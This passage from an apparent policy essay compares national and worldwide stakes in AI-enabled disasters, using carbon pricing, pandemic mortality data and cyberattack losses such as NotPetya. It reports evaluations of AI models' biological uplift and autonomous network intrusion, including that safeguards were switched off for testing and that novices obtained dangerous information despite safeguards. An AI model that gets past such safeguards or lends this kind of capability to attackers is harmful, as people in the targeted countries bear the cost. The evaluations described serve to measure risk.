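Only a small country could reach the ratio of 100 in the top row. The American ratio cannot exceed 25, however mild the disaster, because at 25 all of the dead are American.

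The two limits matter at very different levels of severity. An American government that counted lives and expected 40 percent of the gains would need an exposure ratio of 10 before its interest matched the world's. That ratio is impossible in any disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity, or about 820 million people, so above that level such a government will always tolerate more risk than the world should, however badly the United States fares. But the United States could escape entirely, which would make the gap as wide as it can be, in a disaster of almost any severity short of extinction.

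These limits show only what is arithmetically possible. For a disaster to kill 56 percent of humanity and no Americans, it would have to kill 58 percent of everyone else. If a pathogen did this, the United States would have to keep it out despite being one of the world's most connected countries, and also survive the collapse of most of its trading partners. In practice, the largest disasters would probably harm countries fairly evenly.

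### A precedent in the price of carbon

American regulators have already had to choose whether to count harm from climate change nationally or worldwide. The social cost of carbon is the estimated damage, in dollars, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Agencies multiply it by the number of tonnes a rule would avoid and include the result among the rule's benefits. Most of the damage from American emissions falls on other countries, because the gas spreads throughout the atmosphere.

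US agencies began regularly estimating the cost of carbon emissions after a federal court ruling in 2008. At first they made separate estimates, some of national damage and some of worldwide damage, but a government working group then produced common estimates based on worldwide damage. In March 2017, President Trump disbanded the group, and the Environmental Protection Agency began counting only damage inside the United States. *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, compares the earlier and later estimates. With the same economic models and 3 percent discount rate, the estimated cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 fell from $50 to $7, and the estimate for a tonne emitted in 2050 fell from $82 to $11.

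A rule that cost Americans $30 for each tonne avoided would pass easily if each tonne were valued at $50, but fail at $7. If the agency drops the rule, Americans keep all of the savings and suffer about 14 percent of the damage, so the ratio in the gap formula is about 7.

The administration also changed how it discounted future damage. GAO reports that the earlier estimates used rates of 2.5 to 5 percent and the new ones used 3 and 7 percent. With both changes, the official range was $1 to $7, according to the magazine Resources. In the $1 estimate, the higher discount rate cut the figure about as much as leaving out damage in the rest of the world.

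A federal court rejected the domestic count, as the Institute for Policy Integrity reports, and the Biden administration went back to counting worldwide damage in 2021. In 2023 the EPA published much higher estimates. At a 2 percent discount rate, the Cost of Carbon Project's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists them as $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020 and $230 for one emitted in 2030.

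The policy reversed again in 2025. Jeffrey Clark, then the acting head of the White House's regulatory office, told agencies to consider only the domestic effects of emissions unless the law required more (Clark, 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*). He also told them to avoid putting a dollar value on the damage, saying the estimates were too uncertain. Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that this revoked the $190 figure.

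The second Trump administration's EPA accordingly gave no monetary value for the extra climate damage when it proposed repealing limits on power plant emissions, according to E&E News' *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*. Law360's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Greenhouse Gas Rule* reported that the agency made the repeal final in September 2026. The first Trump administration had still counted damage within the United States but left out damage to foreigners, which was 86 percent of the total.

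An estimate that counts only harm to Americans can still be high. In *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*, Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2025) estimate that a tonne emitted in 2030 would do $31 to $85 of damage to the United States alone. Most of them are EPA economists, and the agency's domestic estimate for that year was $8 during the first Trump administration. The 2025 estimate includes the effect of temperature on economic output and deaths from heat and cold, but leaves out many other kinds of harm. Kopits and colleagues add that damage abroad can reach Americans through supply chains, foreign investments and threats to national security, and that this needs more research.

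Their range implies an American share of between 13 and 37 percent when divided by the EPA's worldwide figure of $230. The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different models. The American share in an extinction, counted in dollars, is about 26 percent, which lies between those two figures. So even for climate change, which economists have studied for decades, the evidence does not settle whether the American gap is wider or narrower than it would be in an extinction.

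Katharine Ricke and colleagues published the first estimates for individual countries in 2018. They put the worldwide cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide at $417, with $86 of it falling on India, $48 on the United States and $24 on China. Inside Climate News' *Climate Change Will Cost U.S. More in Economic Damage Than Any Other* reports Ricke's observation that the American figure alone was close to what the Obama administration had used for the whole world. An American regulator who accepted that figure could count only harm to the United States and still be about as strict as Obama's regulators. The gap would remain, since the worldwide cost was almost nine times the American one.

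Ricke and colleagues calculated that if every country charged its own emitters only for the damage done at home, the charges would cover about 5 percent of the worldwide harm. In their main estimates, Russia, Canada and northern Europe gain from warming. A country that gains from a disaster has a negative exposure ratio, so no level of risk would be too high for it. But when the researchers allowed temperature to have longer-lasting effects on growth, Russia and Canada were among the biggest losers.

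Agarwala and Tol (2026), in *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon*, criticise these estimates for relying on a statistical model that exaggerates damage in hot countries and understates it in cold ones. They produce their own national figures, which measure the harm that each country's emissions do to itself and add up to the worldwide cost. They then calculate each country's net liability, which is the harm it does to others minus the harm others do to it. A country is a net debtor if its share of the world's emissions is larger than its share of the harm. The gap formula makes a similar comparison, with the share of gains in place of the share of emissions.

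In Agarwala and Tol's main results, the net debtors are mostly middle-income countries with carbon-intensive economies. Poor countries would receive compensation because they emit little and are vulnerable. Rich countries would also receive it, because their emissions are low for the size of their economies and their losses are large in dollars. Agarwala and Tol note that giving more weight to poor people's losses would shift the harm decidedly towards poorer countries.

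The result for rich countries also depends on how well wealth protects people. In their main results, Agarwala and Tol assume that a country with 1 percent more income per person suffers about 0.36 percent less damage relative to its income. When they make this protection four times as strong, rich countries become net debtors as well, and the compensation due to Burundi exceeds a third of its income.

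## Who would die in an AI-enabled pandemic?

The most capable AI models now far outscore the typical expert on tests of biological knowledge that someone could misuse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports this result for a model that OpenAI released in November 2026, with no sudden jump over earlier models. OpenAI rates the model "High" for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). If AI lets more people attempt an attack, a pandemic becomes more likely, but the best evidence on which countries would suffer most comes from past pandemics, and it is mixed. Influenza in 1918 killed far more people in poor places than in rich ones, while COVID-19 killed Americans at about one and a half times the world's average rate.

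### How much AI helps an attacker

AI greatly helps novices with biology problems that can be solved at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses.

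AI's effect on laboratory work is harder to judge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted hands-on tasks over eight weeks. Participants who could use AI did not succeed significantly more often than those with only the internet. Some readers concluded that the main barrier was practical skill and that chatbots cannot teach it.

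Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that, in one task, about half of the people whom the trial had credited with a sound plan had gone into the laboratory with one that could not work. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what a novice could do with a current model.

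Trained scientists need less help. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) counts five cases. "Could support" can also describe legitimate research, so the cases do not prove that anyone was building a weapon.

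AI's designs may also be less original than they seem. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, a blog post by eukaryote (2026), disputes a prominent claim that AI had created new viruses that infect bacteria, and argues that the model had largely learned to reproduce a virus in its training data. If that is right, an early AI-enabled pandemic might resemble a known disease, and past outbreaks would be a reasonable guide to who would die.

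### Why the same disease kills at different rates

A country's death rate in a pandemic is the share of its people who catch the disease multiplied by the share of those infected who die. If 40 percent of people catch a disease that kills 1 percent of those it infects, the country loses 0.4 percent of its population. A country with half the infection rate and half the fatality rate loses 0.1 percent, a quarter as much, so moderate advantages in both rates can produce a large difference in deaths.

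Crowding, customs and government restrictions affect how many people catch the disease, while age, earlier illness and medical care affect how many of them die. The age of a rich country's population can raise or lower its death toll, depending on the disease. Germany and Iran have populations of similar size, but about 2.5 times as many people die in Germany in a normal year, mainly because Germans are older. A disease that raised everyone's ordinary risk of death by the same proportion would therefore kill about 2.5 times as many Germans as Iranians. The 1918 influenza mostly killed young adults, so an old population was less of a disadvantage then.

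Hospitals give a rich country much less protection once they are full. Suppose a disease kills 10 percent of patients who get no hospital care and 5 percent of those who do. A rich country with a bed for every patient has half the fatality rate of a poor country with no beds. If the outbreak produces ten patients for every bed in the rich country, its fatality rate rises to 9.5 percent, close to the poor country's 10 percent.

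### What the death registers of 1918 imply

Only some countries kept good records of deaths in 1918. Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2006), in *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, used these records to calculate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. They drew on registers from 1915 to 1923 for 27 countries, 24 American states and 9 Indian provinces, according to CIDRAP News' *Study: 1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million* (2006). Excess deaths ranged from 0.25 percent of the population in Wisconsin to 7.8 percent in India's Central Provinces and Berar, a rate 31 times as high.

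Murray and colleagues then used regression to estimate how death rates varied with income. Income per person explained about half of the variation in death rates. A 10 percent higher income was associated with a 9 to 10 percent lower death rate, so places with twice the income had roughly half the death rate. Latitude made no significant difference. They think income mattered mainly because it affected nutrition, existing illness, living conditions and basic nursing care.

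Applying this relation to 2004 populations and incomes gave an estimate of 62 million deaths from a similar virus, with a range of 51 million to 81 million. Developing countries would suffer 96 percent of these deaths. Southeast Asia would account for 30 percent of the total and sub-Saharan Africa for 29 percent.

Rich countries had roughly 15 percent of the world's 6.4 billion people in 2004, so with 4 percent of the deaths their exposure ratio would be about 0.27. The ratio for the United States would be even lower, at about 0.1, because its projected 297,000 deaths were about 0.5 percent of the total and it had 4.6 percent of the world's people. A government with that ratio that expected 40 percent of the gains from an AI project, as in the earlier examples, would tolerate about 100 times as much risk of such a pandemic as the world should. For a risk of extinction, it would tolerate 10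 times as much as the world should.

The American gap would still be wider than in an extinction if the deaths were valued in dollars. If doubling a country's income halves its death rate but doubles the value it places on each life, the dollar loss per person is about the same everywhere. The American exposure ratio in dollars would then be near 1, compared with 6.5 in an extinction.

These results depend on how much wealth would protect people against a virus like that of 1918, and there are good reasons to doubt the projection for rich countries. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson pointed out that it implies a death rate in the developed world a third of the 1918 rate, which he called "perhaps a rather optimistic conclusion." Rich countries in 2004 also had incomes far above any in the 1918 data, so the regression had to extrapolate.

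Tripling the deaths in rich countries would raise their exposure ratio to about 0.74, which is still below 1. The US health department expected 1.9 million American deaths in a pandemic like that of 1918, more than six times the projection by Murray and colleagues. With that many American deaths, and deaths elsewhere as projected, the American ratio would be about 0.65, and the United States would tolerate about 15 times as much risk as the world should. The direction of the result therefore holds despite the criticism, but its size could easily be wrong by a factor of six.

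Michael Osterholm, who directs an infectious disease research centre in Minnesota, told CIDRAP News that he rejected even the claim that poor countries would fare worse than rich ones. He said that rich economies rely on just-in-time deliveries, that their hospitals have almost no spare room, and that about 80 percent of pharmaceutical products are made offshore. "We'll be lucky to have 1918 medical care," he said. He added that people who know how to grow their own food might cope better with shortages.

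The much milder 2009 influenza pandemic fits the pattern that Murray and colleagues describe. The US CDC (2012) and its partners estimated that it killed between 151,700 and 575,400 people in its first year, and that a disproportionate number of them died in Southeast Asia and Africa.

### How COVID-19 broke the pattern

COVID-19 was worse for rich countries than the 1918 data suggested. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) gives an estimate of 14.83 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The shares by income group in the table come from the Pan American Health Organization's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*. The population shares are approximate.

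| Country or group | Share of excess deaths | Share of world population | Exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 32% | 17.8% | 1.8 |
| Russia | 7.2% | 1.86% | 3.9 |
| Indonesia | 6.9% | 3.5% | 2.0 |
| United States | 6.3% | 4.2% | 1.5 |
| All high-income countries | 15% | 16% | 0.9 |
| All upper-middle-income countries | 28% | 32% | 0.9 |
| All lower-middle-income countries | 53% | 43% | 1.2 |
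| All low-income countries | 4% | 9% | 0.4 |

With an American exposure ratio of 1.5 and the same 40 percent assumption, the United States would tolerate about 7 times as much risk as the world should, compared with 10 times for extinction risk.

The very low figure for the poorest countries is partly due to their young populations and partly to a lack of data. Only 6 of the 47 countries in the World Health Organization's (WHO's) Africa region had monthly national death counts, so Msemburi and colleagues estimated the rest with a statistical model. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, which pools results from 79 countries, suggests a larger role for wealth. It puts excess deaths at 76 per 100,000 people in high-income countries, 133 in lower-middle-income countries and 150 in upper-middle-income countries. However, those 79 countries contain only 2.2 billion people.

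Recorded COVID-19 deaths are a much worse guide. Governments had reported 5.42 million by the end of 2021, little more than a third of excess deaths. The United States had recorded about 820,000, or 15 percent of the official total, which would give it an exposure ratio of 3.6. India had recorded about 480,000, which would give it a ratio of 0.5. Relying on these counts would greatly overstate how exposed the United States was relative to other countries.

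India disputes the higher estimate. Michigan Public (2022) reported that India's health ministry "strongly objects" to the use of mathematical models and wanted WHO to use the data India had supplied. Msemburi and colleagues scaled up death counts from 17 of India's 36 states and territories, and give a range of 3.31 million to 6.45 million deaths. If India's official count were correct and every other estimate stayed the same, the American exposure ratio would be 2.1 instead of 1.5, so Americans died at an above-average rate under either figure.

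Pandemic deaths are still undercounted. WHO's *World health statistics 2026: a visual summary* (2026) estimates that there were 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, compared with 7.0 million recorded COVID-19 deaths. It also estimates that useful information about the cause of death was available for only about a fifth of deaths worldwide in 2023. In a future pandemic, governments might not know for years how many people had died abroad.

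China's experience differed sharply from America's. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* reports about 24 excess deaths per 100,000 people a year for a region made up of East Asia, Southeast Asia and Oceania, where most people are Chinese. The worldwide rate was about 100, so the region's exposure ratio was about 0.24. If China had the same ratio and would get 30 percent of an AI project's gains, its tolerated risk would be about 7 times the world's, up from 1.8 times in an extinction and close to the American figure. These estimates understate China's exposure because they stop at the end of 2021, a year before China lifted its strict controls.

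Wealth did not guarantee a low death rate. Countries with older populations did not always have higher death rates, either. Japan's people are older on average than America's, yet Japan had fewer deaths than expected over the two years. Msemburi and colleagues warn against using such comparisons to rank governments, since population density, public behaviour and the timing of new variants also affected death rates.

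### The same deaths priced by national income

Valuing COVID-19 deaths in dollars makes rich countries' share of the harm larger. Average income is roughly $70,000 a year in the United States, $40,000 in other high-income countries, $10,000 in upper-middle-income countries, $2,500 in lower-middle-income countries and $800 in low-income ones. If the value of a life is proportional to average income, the United States, with 6.3 percent of the excess deaths, accounts for about 37 percent of the total value of the lives lost, and India, with 32 percent of the deaths, accounts for about 7 percent.

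Measured this way, the American exposure ratio is almost 9, higher than the 6.5 for an extinction, so COVID-19 narrows the American gap in dollars as well as in lives. With 40 percent of the gains and 37 percent of the harm, the United States would tolerate only about 1.1 times as much risk as the world should. An American regulator would seem to have nearly all the motivation it needed, but only because most of the people who died were poor and this measure gives their deaths little weight.

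### Where almost nobody died

Seven countries and territories had fewer deaths than expected across 2020 and 2021: Taiwan, Mongolia, Japan, New Zealand, Iceland, Antigua and Barbuda, and Barbados. All except Mongolia are islands. Australia also had very few excess deaths. An island has few points of entry, so its government can close or screen them before many infected travellers arrive.

This protection was hard to keep up. Twenty countries and territories had fewer deaths than expected in 2020, but only New Zealand and Barbados did in 2021. Closing borders delays the virus, and how many lives the delay saves depends on what becomes available in the meantime. Countries that kept the virus out until their people had vaccines could reopen to a much less deadly disease.

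Neither the United States nor China is an island, but China kept infections low for nearly three years with strict controls inside the country and at its borders. The American exposure ratio shows how badly a large country with many entry points can do without such controls. The United States might respond differently to a disease that killed one in ten of the people it infected, because the government and the public would have much stronger reasons to act.

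### The wait for a vaccine

Excess deaths more than doubled from 4.47 million in 2020 to 10.36 million in 2021, even though the first vaccines were already available. Msemburi and colleagues explain that the virus had reached large populations that had been less affected before, where infections rose faster than vaccination. A huge wave in India accounts for nearly all of the sharp rise in mid-2021. The more dangerous Delta variant spread at the same time, so it is hard to say how many of these deaths an earlier supply of vaccines would have prevented.

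A simple example shows how vaccine delays affect the national-global gap. Suppose a disease kills 0.1 percent of each country's people every month until that country gets a vaccine, and then the deaths there stop. The United States makes the vaccine and gets it before the rest of the world.

| Months until Americans have it | Months until everyone else has it | Share of humanity killed | American exposure ratio | American tolerated risk compared with the world's |
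|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | 2.4% | 0.51 | 20 times |
| 3 | 15 | 1.5% | 0.21 | 48 times |
| 12 | 15 | 1.5% | 0.81 | 12 times |

In the second row, faster research brings the vaccine to everyone nine months earlier. This saves a great many lives, including three quarters of the Americans who would have died but only three eighths of those who would have died elsewhere. The gap between Americans and everyone else more than doubles because other countries still get the vaccine a year after America does. In the third row, research is no faster, but the vaccine reaches other countries nine months sooner. This saves almost as many lives and nearly closes the gap.

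The example is too simple. No country vaccinates everybody in a day, and infections fall as people become immune or change their behaviour. Some people also refuse available vaccines, which Msemburi and colleagues suggest may have been one influence on the death toll in 2021. A more realistic model would give different numbers, but a country that vaccinated first would still have lower relative exposure if other countries had to wait a long time. The example also leaves out the economic harm that could spread from unvaccinated countries to vaccinated ones, and how being protected affects a country's willingness to prevent a disaster.

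Governments have tried to shorten the wait through the legally binding Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's member states adopted on 20 May 2025. They left for later a crucial annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under it, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get rapid, fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

The annex is still unfinished. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that negotiators met again in November 2026 and now aim to have a text ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027. In September they still disagreed about what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories and sequence databases should take part, and how an advisory group should report. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS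 negotiations*, describes calm talks and quotes no delegate who wanted to rush to meet a deadline. But one of the agreement's architects warned against delay that month, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, has since returned to help lead the talks, as Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*.

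Even a finished annex might do little in an AI-enabled pandemic. In January 2025 President Trump ordered American officials to stop negotiating the agreement and began withdrawing the United States from WHO. Trading samples for vaccines also works best when a new disease appears in a poor country and vaccine makers elsewhere need samples of it. If an attacker released a pathogen in a developer state, that state would have its own samples and less reason to offer vaccines in exchange for them.

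### What an engineered pathogen would change

An attacker could choose where a pandemic began, and someone hostile to the United States might start one there. Other countries would then have more time to prepare, though less if the disease spread quickly. If infections doubled every four days, a country that began with a hundredth as many cases would reach the same number only about 27 days later. It could use those weeks to close its borders, but they would make little difference if it had to wait a year for a vaccine. Deliberate release would therefore raise the target's exposure most in an outbreak that other countries could contain.

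If existing drugs did not work, rich countries would lose some of the protection they normally buy. Their drug stockpiles would be useless, and their hospitals could offer little beyond basic care. Death rates in rich and poor countries would move closer together, and could be fairly even, until someone developed a treatment. They would then move apart again, and could be very uneven in the pandemic's second year, because the countries with the laboratories and factories would probably treat their own people first.

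Higher lethality could narrow some differences between countries and widen others. More severe cases would fill hospitals sooner, reducing the advantage of having more beds. But fear would make people stay at home and governments close borders, and these measures work best where people have savings, food in the house and jobs they can do remotely. A more lethal disease might therefore increase the difference between countries that can isolate themselves and countries that cannot.

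The ages of the victims could matter as much as any of this. COVID-19 largely spared the poorest countries because it was most dangerous to the old. A pathogen that killed young adults, as the 1918 virus did, would remove that protection. Africa would be especially exposed, and HIV could add to the danger there. Ferguson noted in 2006 that nobody knew how pandemic influenza would affect the 35 million people then living with HIV, a virus that did not exist in 1918.

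A rich country would most plausibly lose its advantage altogether if essential services collapsed. If enough drivers, nurses and power station workers were ill or afraid to go to work, people who never caught the disease could die from a lack of insulin, clean water or heating. Osterholm's argument about just-in-time deliveries applies most strongly here. Poor countries would suffer too, since many import food and medicine, but more of their people already live without the services that would fail.

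Only a severe collapse of services would cancel out the advantage Americans gain from an early vaccine. In the example where they get one after three months, the disease kills 0.3 percent of Americans and 1.5 percent of everyone else. Failing services would have to kill about 4 million more Americans, and nobody abroad, to bring the American exposure ratio back up to 1.

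## Which countries would lose most from an AI-enabled attack on infrastructure?

Malware spreads between computers that run the same software. Rich countries have more of those computers and more output that depends on them, so a large cyberattack would probably cost them the most money. Deaths could follow a different pattern, because a long failure of power, water or food supplies is most dangerous where people have little in reserve.

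### What AI can do in a cyberattack

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown software flaws and carry out long attacks without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it within weeks. In July, *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, estimated that a full attack using Mythos would cost $5,000 to $10,000 in computing. The cheapest models could reduce that to as little as $50 to $100, though they may also be less likely to succeed.

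Models have improved quickly since then. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168.

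The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the public would not get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A bank with alert staff would be harder to break into.

There is less evidence on power stations and factories. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos completed the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 tries.

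Real attacks took some months to increase. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement that month warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

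Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos. But a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Aldasoro and colleagues think this could favour attackers even if both sides adopt AI equally fast. Much will also depend on which defenders get access to the best models.

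### What decides the size of a country's loss

A rough estimate of a country's loss is the product of four numbers: the share of its output that depends on digital systems, the share of those systems that the attack disables, the share of the disabled systems' work that people cannot do by hand, and the number of days until the systems are repaired. The table compares two invented countries with average incomes of $70,000 and $2,500.

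| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Output that depends on digital systems | 80% | 30% |
| Share of those systems disabled | 30% | 10% |
| Work that people cannot do by hand | 50% | 20% |
| Days until repair | 10 | 60 |
| Loss, in days of national output | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| Loss per person | $230 | $2.50 |

The rich country loses more than three times as much relative to its output, and over 90 times as much per person in dollars, even though it repairs its systems six times as fast. If the poor country's repairs took 200 days, it would lose 1.2 days of output, the same as the rich country, but still only about $8 per person.

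Repair time varies more than anything else in the table. *Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructures* (2022) describes the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid, which cut off almost 250,000 people for nearly six hours. Repairs can take far longer if an attack destroys equipment. The Idaho National Laboratory showed in 2007 that a cyberattack could physically wreck a generator. Manufacturers currently need 12 to 24 months to build a large transformer, and a year without power would be about 1,500 times as long as the outage in Ukraine.

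Long stoppages also cause most of victims' financial losses. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of attacks on the systems that run physical equipment, finds that lost production and restoration usually cost the most, and that ransoms are typically less than 5 percent of the total. Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid a $4.4 million ransom but lost more than $25 million in revenue each day it was shut.

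How many systems an attack disables depends partly on how many organisations share the same code or supplier. Sharing also weakens the incentive to look for flaws. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that a firm that finds and discloses a flaw may gain less than everyone else who uses the software, so firms probably search too little. A regulator that ignores foreign deaths creates the same kind of externality, but the firm also overlooks benefits to others in its own country.

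The attacker's choice of target can outweigh all of this. A hostile government will aim at its rivals, and the developer states have powerful rivals, including each other. Criminals prefer richer targets, which has helped protect poor countries, but cheaper attacks could change that. If an attack costs $10,000, a criminal seeking profit won't target a clinic that could pay a ransom of only $2,000. If it costs $100, the clinic is worth attacking even if only one attempt in ten succeeds.

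### If the payment system failed

The most detailed estimate of losses by country comes from a scenario that the insurance market Lloyd's built with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. In it, a cyberattack disables a major payment system and disrupts business worldwide. Lloyd's (2023) modelled the effect on output in 107 countries at three levels of severity.

| Severity | Probability | Worldwide loss over five years |
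|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion |
| Severe | 0.50% | About $9 trillion |
| Extreme | 0.12% | $16 trillion |

The middle loss is implied by the other published figures. If one of these attacks happens, the probability-weighted average loss is $3.5 trillion. Multiplying that by the attacks' combined probability of 3.94 percent gives an expected loss of about $140 billion.

Lloyd's probabilities are hard to interpret because it says they cover five years but also calls the mildest attack a 1-in-30-year event. A 1-in-30 chance each year would be about 15 percent over five years. Which reading is right does not affect how the losses are divided among countries.

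The next table uses the $3.5 trillion average. The shares of world output and population are approximate.

| Country or region | Loss | Share of worldwide loss | Share of world output | Share of world population | Exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $1.1 trillion | 31% | 26% | 4% | 7.8 |
| China | $470 billion | 13% | 17% | 17% | 0.8 |
| Japan | $200 billion | 6% | 4% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
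| Africa | $42 billion | 1% | 3% | 18% | 0.07 |

The United States and Japan would bear a larger share of the losses than their share of world output, while China and Africa would bear a smaller one. An American would lose about $3,300 on average and an African about $30. Even relative to income, the American loss is roughly three times as large. Africa's figure may be somewhat too low, since the 107 countries included leave out many others, some of them probably African.

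Service economies lose more because much of what they sell exists only as electronic transactions. A bank, an online shop or an insurer can do almost nothing while payments are down, whereas a steelworks can keep making steel for a while and collect payment later, and a farmer's crops keep growing. A companion page, Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost*, explains that the modellers based countries' losses partly on their e-commerce activity and the productivity of their financial sectors. The high American share therefore comes partly from the modellers' assumptions, which are reasonable for an attack on payments.

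An attack on factories might produce a different ranking. China accounts for nearly 30 percent of the world's manufacturing. If losses followed manufacturing output, its exposure ratio would be about 1.7 instead of 0.8, and the American ratio would fall to around 4.

Lloyd's published the scenario two and a half years before Mythos. It argued that an attack on this scale would have to be extremely sophisticated, because most payment companies run their own software and share little of it. That was a good reason to think the attack unlikely in 2023, but it is much weaker now that a model can break into an unfamiliar network for $168. The probabilities are therefore out of date. The national shares are probably less outdated, since they depend on how much each economy relies on electronic payments.

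The modellers also expected a full recovery by the third year. Cheap, repeated attacks could delay the recovery, and a payments failure could cause a financial crisis if it frightened banks' lenders.

The American exposure ratio is 7.8 for the payments attack, just above the 6.5 for extinction when losses are counted in dollars, so the gap between the risk the United States would tolerate and the risk the world should tolerate is slightly narrower for the attack. China's gap is wider for the attack. If China expected 30 percent of the gains from an AI project, it would tolerate about 2.2 times as much risk of the attack as the world should, compared with about 1.8 times for extinction counted in dollars.

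### NotPetya: aimed at Ukraine, paid for elsewhere

On 27 June 2017, hackers from Russian military intelligence released malware later called NotPetya. They hid it in tax software that businesses in Ukraine had to use, and it scrambled data so that victims could not recover it even by paying a ransom. The hackers aimed to cripple Ukrainian banks, companies and government agencies. But many multinational firms had Ukrainian subsidiaries, and the malware spread through their internal networks to the rest of the world.

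Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, searched company filings and thousands of news articles for firms that NotPetya hit directly. They found loss figures for eight large listed companies.

| Firm | Home country | Reported loss | What the attack disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | United States | $670 million | Drug manufacturing, research and sales |
| FedEx | United States | $400 million | Deliveries by TNT Express, its European subsidiary |
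| Maersk | Denmark | $300 million | Shipping and port terminals |
| Mondelez | United States | $180 million | Food distribution |
| Reckitt Benckiser | United Kingdom | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing |
| Nuance | United States | $92 million | Transcription for hospitals |
| Beiersdorf | Germany | $43 million | Email and some sales |
| WPP | United Kingdom | $15 million | Parts of its advertising business |

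The eight firms lost about $1.8 billion, 74 percent of it at the four American ones. Their customers lost at least another $7.3 billion because they could not get the goods and services they relied on. Those losses were concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers. A country that depends on one port or one importer of medicines would be in a similar position.

Manual work prevented much worse losses at Maersk. The company's volume fell by only 20 percent while it reinstalled 45,000 computers, because staff handled the remaining 80 percent by hand. Workers at its terminals in New York and New Jersey went back to paper. TNT Express was still using manual processes six weeks after the attack.

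*Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (2019) reports that Maersk could recover major parts of its login system only because a power failure had taken one office offline before the malware arrived. It also argues that Maersk could have confined the damage to its Ukrainian business by separating its national networks. WPP's loss was small partly because its systems were not fully integrated. Companies choose how closely to connect their systems based on cost and efficiency, and those choices help determine which countries an attack can reach.

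These figures don't show Ukraine's share of the harm, because Crosignani and colleagues left out hospitals, government agencies and Ukrainian firms. The four American firms' losses came to about $4 per American. Ukraine, with roughly 44 million people, would have lost more per person than the United States if its losses exceeded about $180 million, and more relative to output if they exceeded $8 million. The malware infected most companies operating in Ukraine, so the country's losses very probably exceeded both amounts.

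The American exposure ratio is uncertain too. *Cyber security of OT networks* puts the worldwide cost of NotPetya at about $10 billion. The four American firms' direct losses are 13 percent of that, which gives a ratio of at least 3. If Americans bore 74 percent of the total, the ratio would be about 18. The ratio depends on how much of the $7.3 billion fell on American customers and how much Ukraine lost, so we can't tell from NotPetya whether it was above the 6.5 needed to narrow the American gap.

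A company's nationality is also only a rough guide to who suffered. FedEx's American shareholders bore a loss that began in a European subsidiary, while the late parcels mostly affected people in Europe. The dollar figures leave out other harms. Merck could not supply vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and a vaccine shortage may matter much more than the lost sales.

### CrowdStrike, and why China barely noticed

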